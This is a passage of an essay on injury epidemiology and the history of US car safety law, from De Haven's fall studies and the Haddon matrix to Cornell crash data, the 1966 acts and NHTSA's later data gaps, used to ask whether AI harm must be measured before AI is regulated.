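# Measuring AI harm before regulating it: what injury epidemiology and auto safety history show

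## Injury epidemiology and the vocabulary of harm measurement

Injury epidemiology studies who in a population gets hurt, when, where and by what, and how to prevent those injuries. It developed in the United States between the 1940s and the 1970s, largely through the study of car crashes. In 1966, President Lyndon Johnson signed two acts under which the federal government began to set safety standards for motor vehicles and for the states' highway safety programmes.

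People who think about how to govern AI often cite the history of auto safety as a model. They usually say that legislators could write rules that worked only after researchers had counted and studied car injuries, so AI regulation should also start with counting and studying harm. This argument raises the questions of whether the research on car injuries really had to come before the law, and what follows for AI, where some laws already require developers to report incidents (events in which an AI system's development, use or failure contributed to actual harm) but nobody has statistics like those for roads. Both questions involve terms such as surveillance, rate and hazard, which have more exact meanings in public health than elsewhere. Those meanings are easiest to understand alongside the research that required them.

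### How injury became a scientific subject

In the late 1940s, accidents of all kinds killed about 100,000 Americans a year and disabled about ten million, permanently or temporarily, according to *Accident Prevention* (Armstrong, 1949). Armstrong remarked that people had long accepted such losses as more or less inevitable. The injury researchers Susan Baker and William Haddon later linked much of the folklore about injury to the word "accident", which suggests fate and chance (*Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, 1974). Those who did try to prevent accidents mostly looked for someone's mistake.

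Hugh De Haven took up the study of injury after he was the only survivor of a 1917 mid-air collision between two training aircraft. *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)* (Ramsey, 2015) reports that people at the time believed only luck could save someone in an air crash. De Haven doubted this. Years later he dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet, studied head injuries among hospital patients, and collected newspaper clippings about people who had survived falls from great heights. This work led to his 1942 paper on survival in falls of 50 to 150 feet, which is based on eight cases. In one of them, retold in Madhavan's *Applied Minds*, a 27-year-old woman broke through a pine-board roof and landed on her head at 40 miles per hour. She survived with a cut scalp, grazes and a fractured neck vertebra. In *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader describes another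 of De Haven's cases, in which a worker fell from a smokestack onto loose rubble. De Haven put the force at just under 25,000 pounds, and the man was back on the job after a day in hospital.

A body that falls from height *h* reaches a speed *v*, where *v*² = 2*gh*, ignoring air resistance. If it then slows at a steady rate over a stopping distance *d*, its deceleration is *v*²/2*d*, or *g* × *h*/*d*. In multiples of gravity, the deceleration is therefore the height of the fall divided by the stopping distance. A fall of 100 feet that ends in six inches of soft ground gives 200 *g*. The same fall onto concrete, with perhaps half an inch of give in the body itself, gives 2,400 *g*. A car at 30 miles per hour is moving about as fast as a body that has fallen 30 feet. If the car stops dead and the driver's chest then stops within an inch against a rigid steering shaft, the chest undergoes about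 360 *g*. If the steering column collapses over a foot, the chest undergoes about 30 *g*. In the passage that Nader quotes, De Haven concluded that the body can stand 200 *g* for a brief interval when the force acts across its long axis, and that better structures in cars and aircraft could therefore save people.

De Haven's sample of eight survivors who made the newspapers was badly skewed because it left out the people who fell and died. This is an extreme case of reporting bias (a systematic difference between the events that somebody records and the events that occur), and it made the sample useless for estimating what share of people survive long falls. But De Haven did not need that number. The prevailing view was that such impacts were beyond human tolerance, and a handful of well-documented counterexamples was enough to refute it. De Haven had no rate of any kind, yet Haddon (1980),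 in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, traced much of the modern field to him and contrasted his ability to observe and interpret with the ability only to count and analyse. This already casts some doubt on the idea that counting must come first, though a finding about what the body can withstand does not measure how many people cars were killing.

John Gordon, of the Harvard School of Public Health, studied injuries in populations. In a 1949 paper, he compared a typhoid outbreak in a circus troupe with a nightclub fire and found that deaths in both clustered sharply at the start (recounted in Hulme and Finch, 2015, *From monocausality to systems thinking*). Gordon argued that injuries, like infections, have seasons and long-term trends, and differ between town and country and between rich and poor. The scheme that epidemiologists used for infections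 ought therefore to work for injuries too: a host (the person), an agent (for an infection, the germ) and an environment in which they meet.

The difficulty was identifying the agent of an injury. Gordon proposed objects such as a glass-panelled door or a loose board. Haddon thought this was plainly wrong, because an agent in the strict sense is something without which the damage cannot occur. The typhoid germ meets that definition for typhoid, but a glass door does not meet it for cuts, since many cuts have other causes.

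In 1961, the psychologist James Gibson identified energy as the agent of injury. "Injuries to a living organism can be produced only by some energy interchange," he wrote in a passage Haddon quotes, and the energy could be mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. Haddon reached nearly the same idea three months later without having read Gibson. He extended it to cases in which something interferes with the body's own energy exchange, as water does in drowning and carbon monoxide in poisoning. In a car crash, the agent is mechanical energy, and the car carries it to the person much as a mosquito carries the malaria parasite.

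This has practical consequences. Energy injures people only above a threshold, which depends on how much of it arrives, how fast, and how robust the person is. Whatever reduces the amount or slows the transfer will therefore prevent injury, regardless of what started the sequence. Baker and Haddon cite a test in which a researcher named Stapp, properly strapped in, went from 632 miles per hour to rest in 1.4 seconds and suffered no permanent injury. (That averages about 21 *g*, far less than De Haven's figure, but for much longer than any of his falls took to end.)

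Most of this account of the lineage comes from Haddon, who was part of it. Later accounts, such as *Injuries are not accidents* (Bonilla-Escobar and Gutiérrez, 2014), follow his order of events and cite him for it. *Launching injury epidemiology* (Li and DiMaggio, 2014) starts earlier, with research from the 1930s that includes a 1938 study of alcohol in traffic accidents, so injury epidemiology did not begin in 1942. But Kraus (2014), in *A journey to and through injury epidemiology*, recalls that the literature before the 1960s was sparse, with only a few American reports.

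### Separating the crash from the injury

Doctors have often named a disease by its appearance and renamed it after finding the cause, as when scurvy became ascorbic acid deficiency. Haddon, a physician who became the first head of the federal highway safety agency, wanted the same change for injury. The word "accident" classifies events by how unexpected they are, without identifying how people got hurt. In 1980, Haddon proposed defining an injury as damage to the body that results from an energy exchange and appears within 48 hours.

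When the aim is to explain injuries, the crash is one step in a longer process. Haddon divided that process into three phases in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, apparently written in late 1967. Pre-crash factors, such as drunk driving, a burst tyre or a badly designed road, make a crash more likely. Crash-phase factors determine whether the crash injures anyone and how badly. Post-crash factors, above all emergency care, determine how many of the injured survive.

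Most of the measures in Haddon's paper reduce harm once a crash happens, so someone who thinks only about preventing crashes would miss them. They include steering columns that give way instead of spearing the driver, doors that stay shut, laminated windscreens, roadside poles that break away, and ambulance crews who know first aid. Many of these improve what engineers now call crashworthiness, which is how well a vehicle protects its occupants in a crash. Haddon gave early estimates for a few of the measures. He estimated that the new energy-absorbing steering assemblies reduced driver injuries and deaths by 70 to 80 per cent, and cited Swedish research in which belts that also held the upper body cut occupant deaths by as much as 80 per cent. The steering figure deserves caution because it came from one university group's preliminary work, and Haddon was by then the official in charge of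 the standards.

Haddon used injury counts to answer the objection that crashes were too rare for designers to plan around. The front ends of vehicles injured or killed about a third of a million pedestrians a year. If manufacturers make some ten million vehicles a year (the number his ratio implies), about one vehicle in thirty will injure or kill a pedestrian at some point in its life. By similar reasoning, at least one car in five would injure or kill someone inside it. De Haven's studies of falls could show that better packaging would save a person in a crash, but it took figures for the whole population of cars to show that designers should expect crashes.

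Baker and Haddon also concluded that the best measure need not address the biggest cause. In the studies they cite, between half and three-quarters of the drivers who had apparently caused their own fatal crashes had been drinking, but it does not follow that most of the money should be spent on preventing drink-driving. An airbag or a well-designed guardrail protects people whether the crash began with a drunk driver, an inexperienced one, a brake failure or ice. Haddon's favourite comparison was polio. Keeping children out of swimming pools reduces their contact with the virus, but it depends on everyone's behaviour every summer. Vaccination acts later in the sequence and does not require that constant vigilance.

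Haddon also argued that people can often reduce harm without knowing its exact causes. Pasteurising milk, for example, protects the public even when nobody knows which germs a given batch contains. This counts against any general rule that people must fully understand a hazard before acting on it. But the argument is limited, because in his examples people already knew what the harm was and roughly how it reached them.

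### The Haddon matrix

The Haddon matrix crosses the three phases with three factors (the person, the vehicle and the environment) to give a grid of nine cells. The grid below applies it to an invented crash. A man who has been drinking drives home at night without a seat belt, misses a bend on a country road and hits a concrete bridge pillar. The ambulance takes forty minutes to arrive. Each cell lists one thing that contributed to the harm and, in italics, one measure against it.

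| | Person | Vehicle | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | He has been drinking. *Roadside breath tests* | Worn brakes lengthen the skid. *Yearly inspection* | The bend has no warning sign. *Signs and lighting* |
| During the crash | He is not wearing his belt. *A law on belt use* | The steering shaft hits his chest. *A column that collapses* | The pillar stands bare beside the road. *A guardrail* |
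| After the crash | He is bleeding, and his passenger knows no first aid. *First-aid training* | Fuel leaks and catches fire. *A stronger tank* | The ambulance comes late. *Better dispatch and radio links* |

A planner can go through the grid cell by cell and ask where money is being spent, what research exists, and which measures would do the most for their cost. Haddon's own version has an extra row for results, meaning damage to people, equipment and surroundings. He insisted that the grid was an aid to thinking, not a formula for choosing measures.

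Filling in the Haddon matrix takes judgement. Many users split the environment column into physical and social halves, as Iowa DOT's *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes* does. That sample puts speed of travel in the vehicle column, whereas *A life course approach to injury prevention* puts speeding in the person column. Either choice is defensible, but two agencies that chose differently could not add their tables together. Anyone who draws up a harm taxonomy (a fixed set of categories and severity levels for classifying counted events) will face the same problem.

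Sources disagree about when Haddon devised the matrix, with dates between 1968 and 1972. *Extending classic Haddon's matrix for road safety promotion* (Derakhshani, Sadeghi-Bazarghani and colleagues, 2019) gives 1970. The phases are older and already appear, without a grid, in the paper of late 1967. The earliest reference Haddon himself gave for the matrix in 1980 was *The changing approach to the epidemiology, prevention, and amelioration of trauma* (1968), which he had first delivered as an address to the American Public Health Association (Haddon, 1967). He also listed two papers from 1972. The 1970 date may be a mix-up with his other well-known scheme, a list of ten strategies for reducing damage, which he published that year. On this evidence, 1968 is the best date for the idea in print and 1972 for its later elaboration. The exact year hardly matters for the question about law, because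 all of these dates fall after the acts of 1966. The matrix may have helped regulators organise their work, but it cannot have influenced Congress's decision to give them that work.

### Counts, rates and what goes into them

De Haven, Gibson and Haddon mainly explained how injuries happen. Researchers need more terms to measure how often injuries happen and whether things are getting better.

| Term | Meaning | Car example |
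|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | The continuous, systematic collection and analysis of data on harm in a population | An agency gathers police reports of fatal crashes all year, every year, and analyses them |
| Case definition | The written rule that decides whether an event counts | "A collision on a public road that sends at least one person to hospital" |
| Exposure | The amount of opportunity for harm | The driving that people do |
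| Denominator | The measure of exposure that goes under the count to give a rate | 20 million miles of driving in a town in one year |
| Rate | A count of harms divided by a denominator | Three injuries per million miles |
| Hazard | A circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so | A new car leaves the factory with faulty brakes |
| Near miss | An event that would have caused harm had chance or a safeguard not intervened | The brakes fail at a junction, and the car rolls through without hitting anyone |

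Surveillance here means the routine collection of injury data, not the watching of individuals. Baker and Haddon describe an early American system for consumer products. Every evening, a representative sample of 119 hospital emergency rooms listed the day's product-related injuries on a short form, and a central agency in Washington collected the data overnight by telephone line. Haddon used "hazard" for anything capable of doing damage, including things that were already doing it. The table uses a narrower meaning to keep hazards separate from incidents, so that faulty brakes and injured people are not counted in the same total.

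The wording of a case definition determines which events count. Colombia's National Traffic Code, as quoted by Bonilla-Escobar and Gutiérrez, defines an accident as a generally involuntary event that at least one moving vehicle causes and that damages the people and property involved. A parked car that bursts into flames does not count. Deliberately driving into a crowd probably doesn't either, though the word "generally" leaves room for argument. A crash that breaks a cyclist's wrist but leaves the bicycle undamaged may or may not count, depending on whether "and" requires harm to both people and property. Haddon's 48-hour limit similarly includes a whiplash injury that appears the next day but excludes lead poisoning, which takes longer to show.

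The choice of denominator can change the answer as much as the case definition can. The invented figures below describe a town whose population stays the same while its people drive more.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in car crashes | 40 | 60 |
| Miles driven | 10 million | 20 million |
| Injuries per million miles | 4 | 3 |
| Residents | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Injuries per 1,000 residents | 2 | 3 |

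The injury count has risen by half, but the rate per mile has fallen by a quarter because driving doubled. The rate per resident has risen by half, like the count. All three figures are correct. A driver who wonders whether a ten-mile trip has become safer needs the rate per mile, and by that measure the roads have improved. The town's health department, which has to treat the injured, will care more that a resident's chance of getting hurt in a given year has risen.

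Suppose that in year 5 the police began to include minor injuries that need no hospital visit, and that 24 of the 60 were of this kind. Under the old case definition the count would have been 36, fewer than in year 1, so the apparent rise in injuries would have come entirely from the change in what the police recorded. The rate per mile would have fallen to 1.8, and even the rate per resident would have fallen slightly.

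## What was measured before the 1966 auto safety law

When Congress took up car safety in 1966, it had two main sources of figures. The National Safety Council, a private organisation, published yearly totals of traffic deaths and estimates of injuries. Researchers at Cornell University had spent more than a decade recording what injured people inside crashed cars. Several federal offices held their own data, but none collected crash records from the whole country.

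### Death counts and the driver

Presidents, reporters and the car industry's critics all quoted the Council's figures. Traffic deaths reached 39,969 in 1941, fell to 23,823 in 1943 under wartime rationing of fuel and tyres, and rose to 33,500 by 1946, according to Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety* (2003). Safety officials also divided deaths by miles driven, and by that measure driving was getting safer, with the rate falling from 12 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1941 to 9.8 in 1946.

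President Harry Truman called a national highway safety conference in May 1946. A year later, he told a second conference that the lower death rate had saved at least 6,500 lives and that the first conference deserved most of the credit. But he also said the rate had started to fall in May 1946, before anyone could have carried out the first conference's recommendations.

Those recommendations became the Action Program, which the Council promoted for the next twenty years. The program included better accident records and better roads, but most of it dealt with drivers, through education, licensing, enforcement and publicity. The justification for that emphasis was the claim that drivers cause nine accidents in ten. The death counts did not justify it, because they measured the size of the problem and contained almost nothing about what would reduce it.

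In a 1959 study sent to Congress, the federal Bureau of Public Roads considered this claim "of doubtful validity", according to the Federal Highway Administration's *The Federal Role in Highway Safety* (2024). The Bureau noted that vehicle faults seemed rare partly because crashes destroyed the evidence. Commerce Secretary John Connor later said another reason was that accident reports mostly dealt with traffic violations. A police officer filling in such a report will usually find a driver at fault, because traffic laws do not cover design hazards such as sharp-edged dashboards.

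The Bureau also found little proof that the remedies worked. Studies of driver training had poor controls, and the standard licence tests bore little relation to safety. Publicity was hampered because most drivers think they are better than average. In 1965 the Bureau found that almost entirely different people had accidents each year. Taking drivers who had repeated accidents off the road would therefore barely change the next year's total, although many people blamed a small group of accident-prone drivers.

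Nader complained that nobody had ever determined whether the Action Program worked. The Council replied, in a statement that Weingroff quotes, that the degree of proof "varies widely from section to section". It said that engineering had research behind it, while education and publicity, the driver-centred parts of the programme, needed more. It added that the programme had included a section on vehicle engineering since 1960.

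The injury figures were much less reliable than the death figures. For 1957, the Council estimated 1.4 million traffic injuries and the US Public Health Service estimated nearly 5 million. Different case definitions probably explain part of the gap, but Congress was still dealing with a hazard for which nobody knew the number of injuries to within a factor of three.

### What the Cornell researchers recorded

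The Cornell work began with aircraft in 1942, when De Haven founded Crash Injury Research there with support from the National Research Council. The Civil Aeronautics Board agreed to supply accident data (Flight Safety Foundation, *Hugh DeHaven*). In 1953 he started a second project, Automotive Crash Injury Research. He wanted statistics that engineers could use, and he used them to lobby manufacturers (Gangloff 2013, *Safety in accidents*). The car project's sponsors included the Army's Surgeon General, the National Institutes of Health, Ford and Chrysler. The Army had an obvious interest, because at the height of the Korean War the US armed forces were losing more men to car accidents than to the enemy.

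In each participating state, police in chosen districts filled in a special form and took detailed photographs whenever a crash injured someone in a car. The doctors who examined the injured sent in medical reports, and Cornell's staff coded everything onto punched cards. Twelve states and one city supplied the cases for *Preliminary Report Automobile Side Window Glass* in 1958, and by 1964 the project had drawn on 28 states.

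The coders graded crashes and injuries separately. They graded each crash on a five-level scale, from minor to extreme, according to the forces involved and the damage to the car. They graded injuries as minor (cuts and bruises), nondangerous (most fractures), dangerous (a threat to life) or fatal (death within 24 hours). Because the crash grade did not depend on the injuries, the researchers could compare people in equally violent crashes and ask why some were hurt more badly.

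The best example of this is the work on ejection. *Ejection and Automobile Fatalities* (Tourin, 1958) examined 3,261 cars with 7,337 occupants. About 14 per cent of the occupants were thrown out through a door that sprang open, and 12.1 per cent of those ejected died, against 2.5 per cent of those who stayed inside. These figures contradicted the common belief that someone "thrown clear" of a crash was lucky.

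In those figures, people who were ejected died about five times as often as people who stayed in the car. This overstates the danger of ejection itself, because violent crashes eject more people and also kill more of those who stay inside. Tourin therefore grouped people by seat and crash severity. Within each group, he used the death rate among those who stayed inside to calculate how many of the people ejected through a door would have died if ejection made no difference. In moderately severe crashes, for example, 6 of the 578 right front passengers who stayed inside died. At that rate, one would expect about 1.2 deaths (115 × 6/578) among the 115 who were ejected through a door, but 14 of them died.

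Across all the groups, Tourin expected 53 deaths among the ejected and found 121. So ejection still more than doubled the risk of death, but did not increase it fivefold. The 68 extra deaths were a quarter of the 268 deaths in the whole sample.

To turn that quarter into a national estimate, Tourin needed the number of people who died in passenger cars each year, which the national tables did not give. Tourin started with the 40,000 traffic deaths of 1956, subtracted pedestrians and cyclists, assumed that a quarter of the rest had been in trucks, buses and similar vehicles, and arrived at about 23,700. Preventing all ejection would save roughly 5,500 of those lives a year. That figure includes a guess that the benefit would be 10 per cent instead of 25 in towns, where crashes were milder.

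From 1956, meanwhile, manufacturers fitted American cars with door latches whose metal stop kept them engaged when a crash twisted the door frame. The new latches had done well in the companies' own test crashes. To find out how they did on the road, Garrett (1962), in *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Door Locks on Pre-1956 and Post-1955 Automobiles*, compared 8,606 older cars with 5,529 newer ones in similar crashes. In the newer cars, doors opened 33 per cent less often, ejections fell by 40 per cent, and dangerous or fatal injuries fell by 12 per cent. Garrett estimated that the latches were already saving perhaps 800 lives a year and would save 1,800 if every car had them.

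The latches had mostly prevented ejections in milder crashes, so the ejections that remained came from violent ones. As a result, Garrett found that people ejected from newer models were more likely to suffer dangerous or fatal injuries than people ejected from older ones. Anyone who looked only at ejected occupants would have wrongly concluded that the latches were doing harm.

Seat belts worked better than door latches for people who wore them. A 1960 study by Cornell and California, which Garrett cites, found that belts cut major and fatal injuries by about 35 per cent. But only about 3 per cent of the 54,000 crashed vehicles in the California data had belts, and only a third of the people who had belts available wore them.

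*A Review of ACIR Findings* (1964) summarized ten years of this work. It listed ejection, the steering wheel, the instrument panel and the windshield as the leading sources of injury to car occupants. Belts, latches and padded instrument panels had shown at least some protective effect. The review also listed steering wheels with recessed hubs as a remedy, but these had not yet been shown to protect occupants.

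The Cornell project collected a large research sample but fell well short of national surveillance. Its cases came mainly from rural roads, and it recorded a crash only if someone in the car was hurt. It missed crashes in which seat belts prevented all injuries, so its studies probably understated how much good design could do. They also could not measure injuries per mile driven or the chance that a crash would injure someone.

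### How the findings reached Congress

Lawmakers had access to these findings for ten years before the law. In 1956 Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, held House hearings on traffic safety, and the printed record includes Cornell's list of the leading causes of injury. Haddon testified to the House during the Congress that began in 1961.

In April 1959, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had chaired New York State's committee on traffic safety policy, brought the research to a wider public with his magazine article "Epidemic on the Highways." The article attacked the Council for telling people to drive carefully instead of pressing for safer cars. In 1958 his committee had asked the Council to rate the safety features of different cars, and the Council refused. Part of Moynihan's argument did not depend on statistics. Perhaps a dozen people controlled how American cars were built, so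 it made sense to start with them rather than with the eighty million drivers.

Moynihan was less careful with numbers than the Cornell researchers. He reported that seat belts alone could save 5,500 lives, but Tourin's figure was for preventing every ejection by any means. He also quoted a doctor, C. Hunter Shelden, who thought that safer interiors would prevent 75 per cent of deaths, or 28,500 a year. That is three-quarters of all road deaths, including those of pedestrians, whom safer interiors would not protect. It is also more than Tourin's estimate of all deaths in passenger cars, though Tourin meant that estimate to be cautious.

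Roberts wanted federal safety standards for the cars the government bought. The House passed his bill in 1959 and again in 1962, but it became law only in August 1964. By Nader's account, the industry had blocked it in the Senate until Roberts agreed to support a senator's bill on medical care for commercial fishermen. In June 1965, the General Services Administration, which buys the government's vehicles, issued 17 standards for 1967 models. Several closely match Cornell's list.

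| Source of injury in Cornell's data | Remedy with a measured effect by 1964 | Federal purchasing standard of 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Ejection | Stronger latches and belts | Safety latches and hinges, anchorages for belts |
| Instrument panel | Padding | Padded dash and visors, recessed instruments and controls |
| Steering wheel | None yet | Impact-absorbing wheel and limits on column displacement |
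| Windshield | None yet | Safety glass |

Seven of the seventeen standards addressed causes of injury that Cornell had identified, including the failure of seat anchorages. Most of the others, such as those for reversing lights, wiper design and an exhaust emission control system, had little or nothing to do with the Cornell research. The agency based its standards for steering wheels and windshields on evidence about what hurt people, without waiting for proof that the remedies worked on the road. Nader thought the final standards were far too weak, because the agency had let company engineers comment on the drafts and had ended up endorsing equipment that the companies already sold.

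Nader had read De Haven's 1942 paper as a law student. In *Automobile Design* (Nader, 1965), he told lawyers how to use crash injury research in court. One of his cases involved a 17-year-old girl in a 1949 Ford that collided with another car at 20 to 25 miles per hour. The crash threw her against the gear lever, which pierced her back and left her paralysed. John O. Moore, a former director of the Cornell project, testified for her, and the jury found against Ford. Nader distinguished the first collision, between the car and whatever it hits, from the second, between the occupants and the inside of the car. Cornell had studied the second collision.

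His book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in November 1965. Its first chapter, which became notorious, was about the Chevrolet Corvair's tendency to go out of control and roll over. That tendency is a cause of crashes, not of injury within them, and the Council's statistics could not have confirmed or refuted it because they did not distinguish between models. The Cornell data supported the book's more general argument, that cars should protect people when they crash.

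By then Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut was holding his own hearings on the federal role in traffic safety, which ran from March 1965 to March 1966. Moynihan testified in the first week and praised Haddon's work. Nader had meanwhile written a background report on highway safety for Moynihan at the Labor Department. He testified in February 1966 and asked for "a second line of defense" for people who make mistakes at the wheel. Nader later wrote that the Cornell studies prompted the challenge to the car companies and deeply impressed lawmakers. He had taken part in the events and was writing in praise of De Haven, who had just died, but the hearings and his own earlier article support at least the first claim.

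### Deaths per mile or deaths per person

When officials of the National Safety Council appeared before Ribicoff on 2 February 1966, he asked whether it was valid to measure traffic deaths by miles driven instead of by population. Gene Miller, the Council's statistician, answered that the mileage rate measured deaths "in relation to the exposure to death", and that experts, including those in the federal government, had looked for a better measure without finding one. The Council added in writing that a population rate is useful for comparing car accidents with other causes of death, but doesn't account for growth in the number of vehicles.

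Critics of the mileage rate had figures on their side too. In his book, Nader compared the two rates over a quarter of a century. Deaths per 100 million miles halved between 1940 and 1964, from 11.4 to 5.7. Deaths per 100,000 residents went from 26.1 to 24.9. Both results can be true because

deaths per resident = deaths per mile × miles per resident.

If deaths per mile halved and deaths per person fell by only 5 per cent, the distance each American travelled must have risen by about 90 per cent on average. This extra travel offset almost all the benefit of safer driving per mile.

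Miller and Ribicoff were asking different questions, like the driver and the health department in the earlier town example, and each used a denominator that suited his question. The Council was wrong to treat a falling death rate per mile as proof that its programme worked. Better roads could also lower the rate, since limited-access highways had a third to a half the fatality rate of ordinary highways. Better hospitals could lower it too, and Moynihan thought medicine was the most likely explanation. When surgeons save a crash victim, that person is counted as injured rather than dead, so neither death rate includes the harm.

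Neither denominator could settle the dispute between those who blamed drivers and those who blamed cars. The mileage rate is itself a product:

deaths per mile = crashes per mile × deaths per crash.

Driver training is meant to reduce how often people crash, and crashworthiness is meant to reduce their chance of dying when they do. A single national death rate combines the two. To measure how well cars protect people, researchers have to count the people in crashes and find out which of them die, as the Cornell researchers did for crashes that caused injury.

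| Measure | Figures | What it made visible |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | 11.4 in 1940, 5.7 in 1964 | An average mile had become half as dangerous |
| Deaths per 100,000 residents | 26.1 in 1940, 24.9 in 1964 | A person's yearly risk had hardly changed |
| Deaths per 100 occupants in injury crashes | 12.1 if ejected, 2.5 if not | Survival depended partly on whether the doors stayed shut |

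### Why Congress acted in 1966

For years the Council had been able to answer a rising death toll by pointing to a falling death rate, but by the time of this exchange the rate was rising too. At the opening of his hearings, Ribicoff had read out the Council's figures: 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles in 1962, 5.5 in 1963 and 5.7 in 1964. He warned that if the increase continued, 100,000 people a year would be dying by 1975.

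In *Cars and Carnage*, Tedlow and Hundt (1992) treat this reversal as a cause of the law. Their series, from the economist Robert Crandall and colleagues, shows the rate falling from 8.8 in 1947 to 5.2 in 1961, then rising to 5.5 over the next four years. Congress heard about a steeper rise, and official statisticians later revised many of the figures from that time. The increase was modest in both versions. Congress had set no standards for cars in 1956, when the Bureau of Public Roads put the rate at 5.6.

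More driving also accounted for much of the rise in deaths. Figures available at the time put deaths at about 38,100 in 1961, or 5.2 per 100 million vehicle miles, and about 48,000 in 1964, or 5.7 per 100 million. At the 1961 rate, the miles driven in 1964 would have produced about 43,800 deaths. So roughly 5,700 of the 9,900 extra deaths came from more driving and 4,200 from the higher rate. The total number of deaths probably mattered more in politics than either component. University of Delaware's *Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety* attributes public pressure on Congress to the Council's estimate of 49,000 deaths in 1965 and to Nader's book.

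President Johnson promised a highway safety bill in January 1966 and sent his proposals to Congress on 2 March, so the General Motors scandal, the best-known explanation of the law, cannot be why there was a bill. In early March newspapers and magazines reported that the company had hired private detectives to find something to discredit Nader. General Motors admitted to an investigation on 9 March, and on 22 March its president, James Roche, apologised to Ribicoff's subcommittee on national television.

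It may well explain why the bill became so strict. Johnson's version allowed the government to set standards for cars but did not require it to. Time's *Toward Safer Cars* reports that when the committees began their hearings in March, members complained that this did not go far enough, and Ribicoff wanted the standards to be compulsory. The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Traffic safety* (1966) dates its hearings from 16 March to 6 April, so Roche apologised while senators were considering the text. The car makers at first wanted no bill but ended up asking for mandatory standards, though with a large role for the states. A reporter for *Automotive News* wrote that the House then toughened its version to avoid looking as if it had sold out to the industry. This is one journalist's interpretation, but it fits the sequence of events.

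Tedlow and Hundt also mention a third explanation, that federal purchasing rules and new state laws helped bring about national regulation. Some evidence supports this. Pyle told Ribicoff that state laws were the main reason manufacturers had adopted seat belts, and Johnson warned state governors that without a federal law there would be fifty different standards. But the manufacturers kept asking Congress to work through a joint commission of the states, which suggests that they feared federal regulation more than differing state standards. And when Pyle claimed that the purchasing standards were already changing all cars, Ribicoff flatly disagreed.

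### Did the data have to come first?

People who cite this history may mean that injury data was enough to produce the law, that it shaped what the law required, or that the law could not have passed without it.

The record shows most clearly that measurement alone was not enough to bring about regulation. Cornell's main findings appeared in a congressional document in 1956, but Congress required nothing of private cars for another ten years. Even the modest bill on government cars needed a bargain about fishermen. Manufacturers responded to the data sooner, changing their door latches before any law required it. But Moynihan reported that they refused to fit seat belt mountings in all cars, mainly because of the cost, which was about 50 cents a car.

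There is good evidence that the data shaped the law. Truman's conferences had produced a programme about drivers, and in 1965 Congress was still asking the states for voluntary safety programmes. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 made vehicles subject to federal regulation. Its definition of safety covers both the risk of an accident and the risk of death or injury once one has happened, a distinction De Haven and the Cornell researchers had used. The act also set a deadline of 31 January 1967 for the first standards, less than five months after Johnson signed it. That left no time for new research, so officials would have to rely on existing knowledge. Johnson chose Haddon to run the programme.

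It is harder to judge whether the data was necessary, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the Cornell studies. The case against car design would have rested on De Haven's physics, lawsuits, and doctors' estimates such as Shelden's. It would have been easier to dismiss, and a law about drivers alone would have been more likely. But Moynihan's point about the dozen people who controlled car design would still have applied, and the death toll would have been the same. The record gives some support to the idea that Congress needed research on injuries to pass this kind of law. The research it had used a sample from selected districts.

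Congress passed the 1966 auto safety laws without first having a national system for measuring harm. It had no reliable count of injuries, no comparison of one model with another, and no agreed account of why crashes happened. Nader told the senators that engineers could interrupt the sequence leading to an injury before anyone fully understood its causes. When Johnson signed the two acts on 9 September 1966, he said nobody knew for certain whether faulty brakes, soft road shoulders, drunk drivers or even deer caused more accidents. The second act, the Highway Safety Act, required every state to keep accident records and investigate the probable causes of accidents, injuries and deaths.

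## What was measured only after the law, and what the delay cost

Federal officials began to regulate cars before anyone could count crashes nationwide. The first federal standards for all new cars took effect in 1968. A national census of fatal crashes started in 1975, and a national sample of other crashes produced its first data in 1979. By 1975 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which succeeded the agency Haddon had run, already had more than 40 standards in force. The best account of the evidence behind those standards is a study that Congress requested in late 1974, when it could not decide whether to pay for crash recorders.

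### What officials knew in 1975

A crash recorder logs how sharply a car slows down in an impact. NHTSA wanted to install 100,000 of them in ordinary cars, in a five-year programme costing about $14.5 million. After three years of testimony, Congress withheld the money and asked its Office of Technology Assessment whether the agency needed more data. *Automobile Collision Data* (1975), the office's report, concluded that it did. NHTSA had spent $15.8 million on crash data over the previous three years, but officials still could not use the results to justify a new standard or measure the benefit of an old one.

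Only the standards for seat belts, head restraints, energy-absorbing steering columns and windscreens that resist penetration had convincing statistical evidence behind them. Even these four may be too many, because elsewhere the study calls only the belts and columns highly successful, and on limited evidence. The other standards rested on intuition, judgement and a little experience. The Office still thought the standards as a group were probably worth more than the $2.5 billion a year they cost car buyers, but nobody could tell which ones to keep.

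Officials had little evidence of how well seat belts prevented deaths. For lap belts, the only statistical evidence came from North Carolina, where they appeared to prevent 75 per cent of deaths, while NHTSA estimated 22 per cent. For belts with a shoulder strap, NHTSA estimated 31 per cent, while Swedish experience suggested 90 per cent.

NHTSA had derived its estimates from a curve showing what share of frontal-crash deaths occurred below each speed. For 51 fatal frontal crashes, General Motors had judged how fast each car would have had to hit a rigid barrier to suffer the same damage, and Ford had added a few of its own cases. Based on laboratory crashes with dummies and cadavers, NHTSA assumed that a lap belt saved everyone up to 25 miles per hour and nobody above that, so it took the share of deaths below 25 miles per hour as the share that lap belts would prevent. Officials read the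 curve at 30 miles per hour for shoulder belts and at 35 for air bags.

The Office suggested three reasons for the gap between these estimates and the field results. Crashes in Sweden and North Carolina might not resemble American crashes in general, belts might work at higher speeds than NHTSA assumed, or the companies might have overestimated the speeds at which people died. Careful drivers may also have been more likely to wear belts, which would have made the field results look too good.

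These errors mattered because NHTSA wanted to require passive restraints, such as air bags, which work without any action by the occupant. They would cost car buyers $1.5 billion to $3 billion a year more than belts did, and estimates of the additional lives saved ranged from 3,000 to 8,900 a year. James Gregory, who ran NHTSA, told senators that the lack of precise data "makes us guess", and that the guesses might cost consumers millions for protection they did not need.

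### Small files, slow files and skewed files

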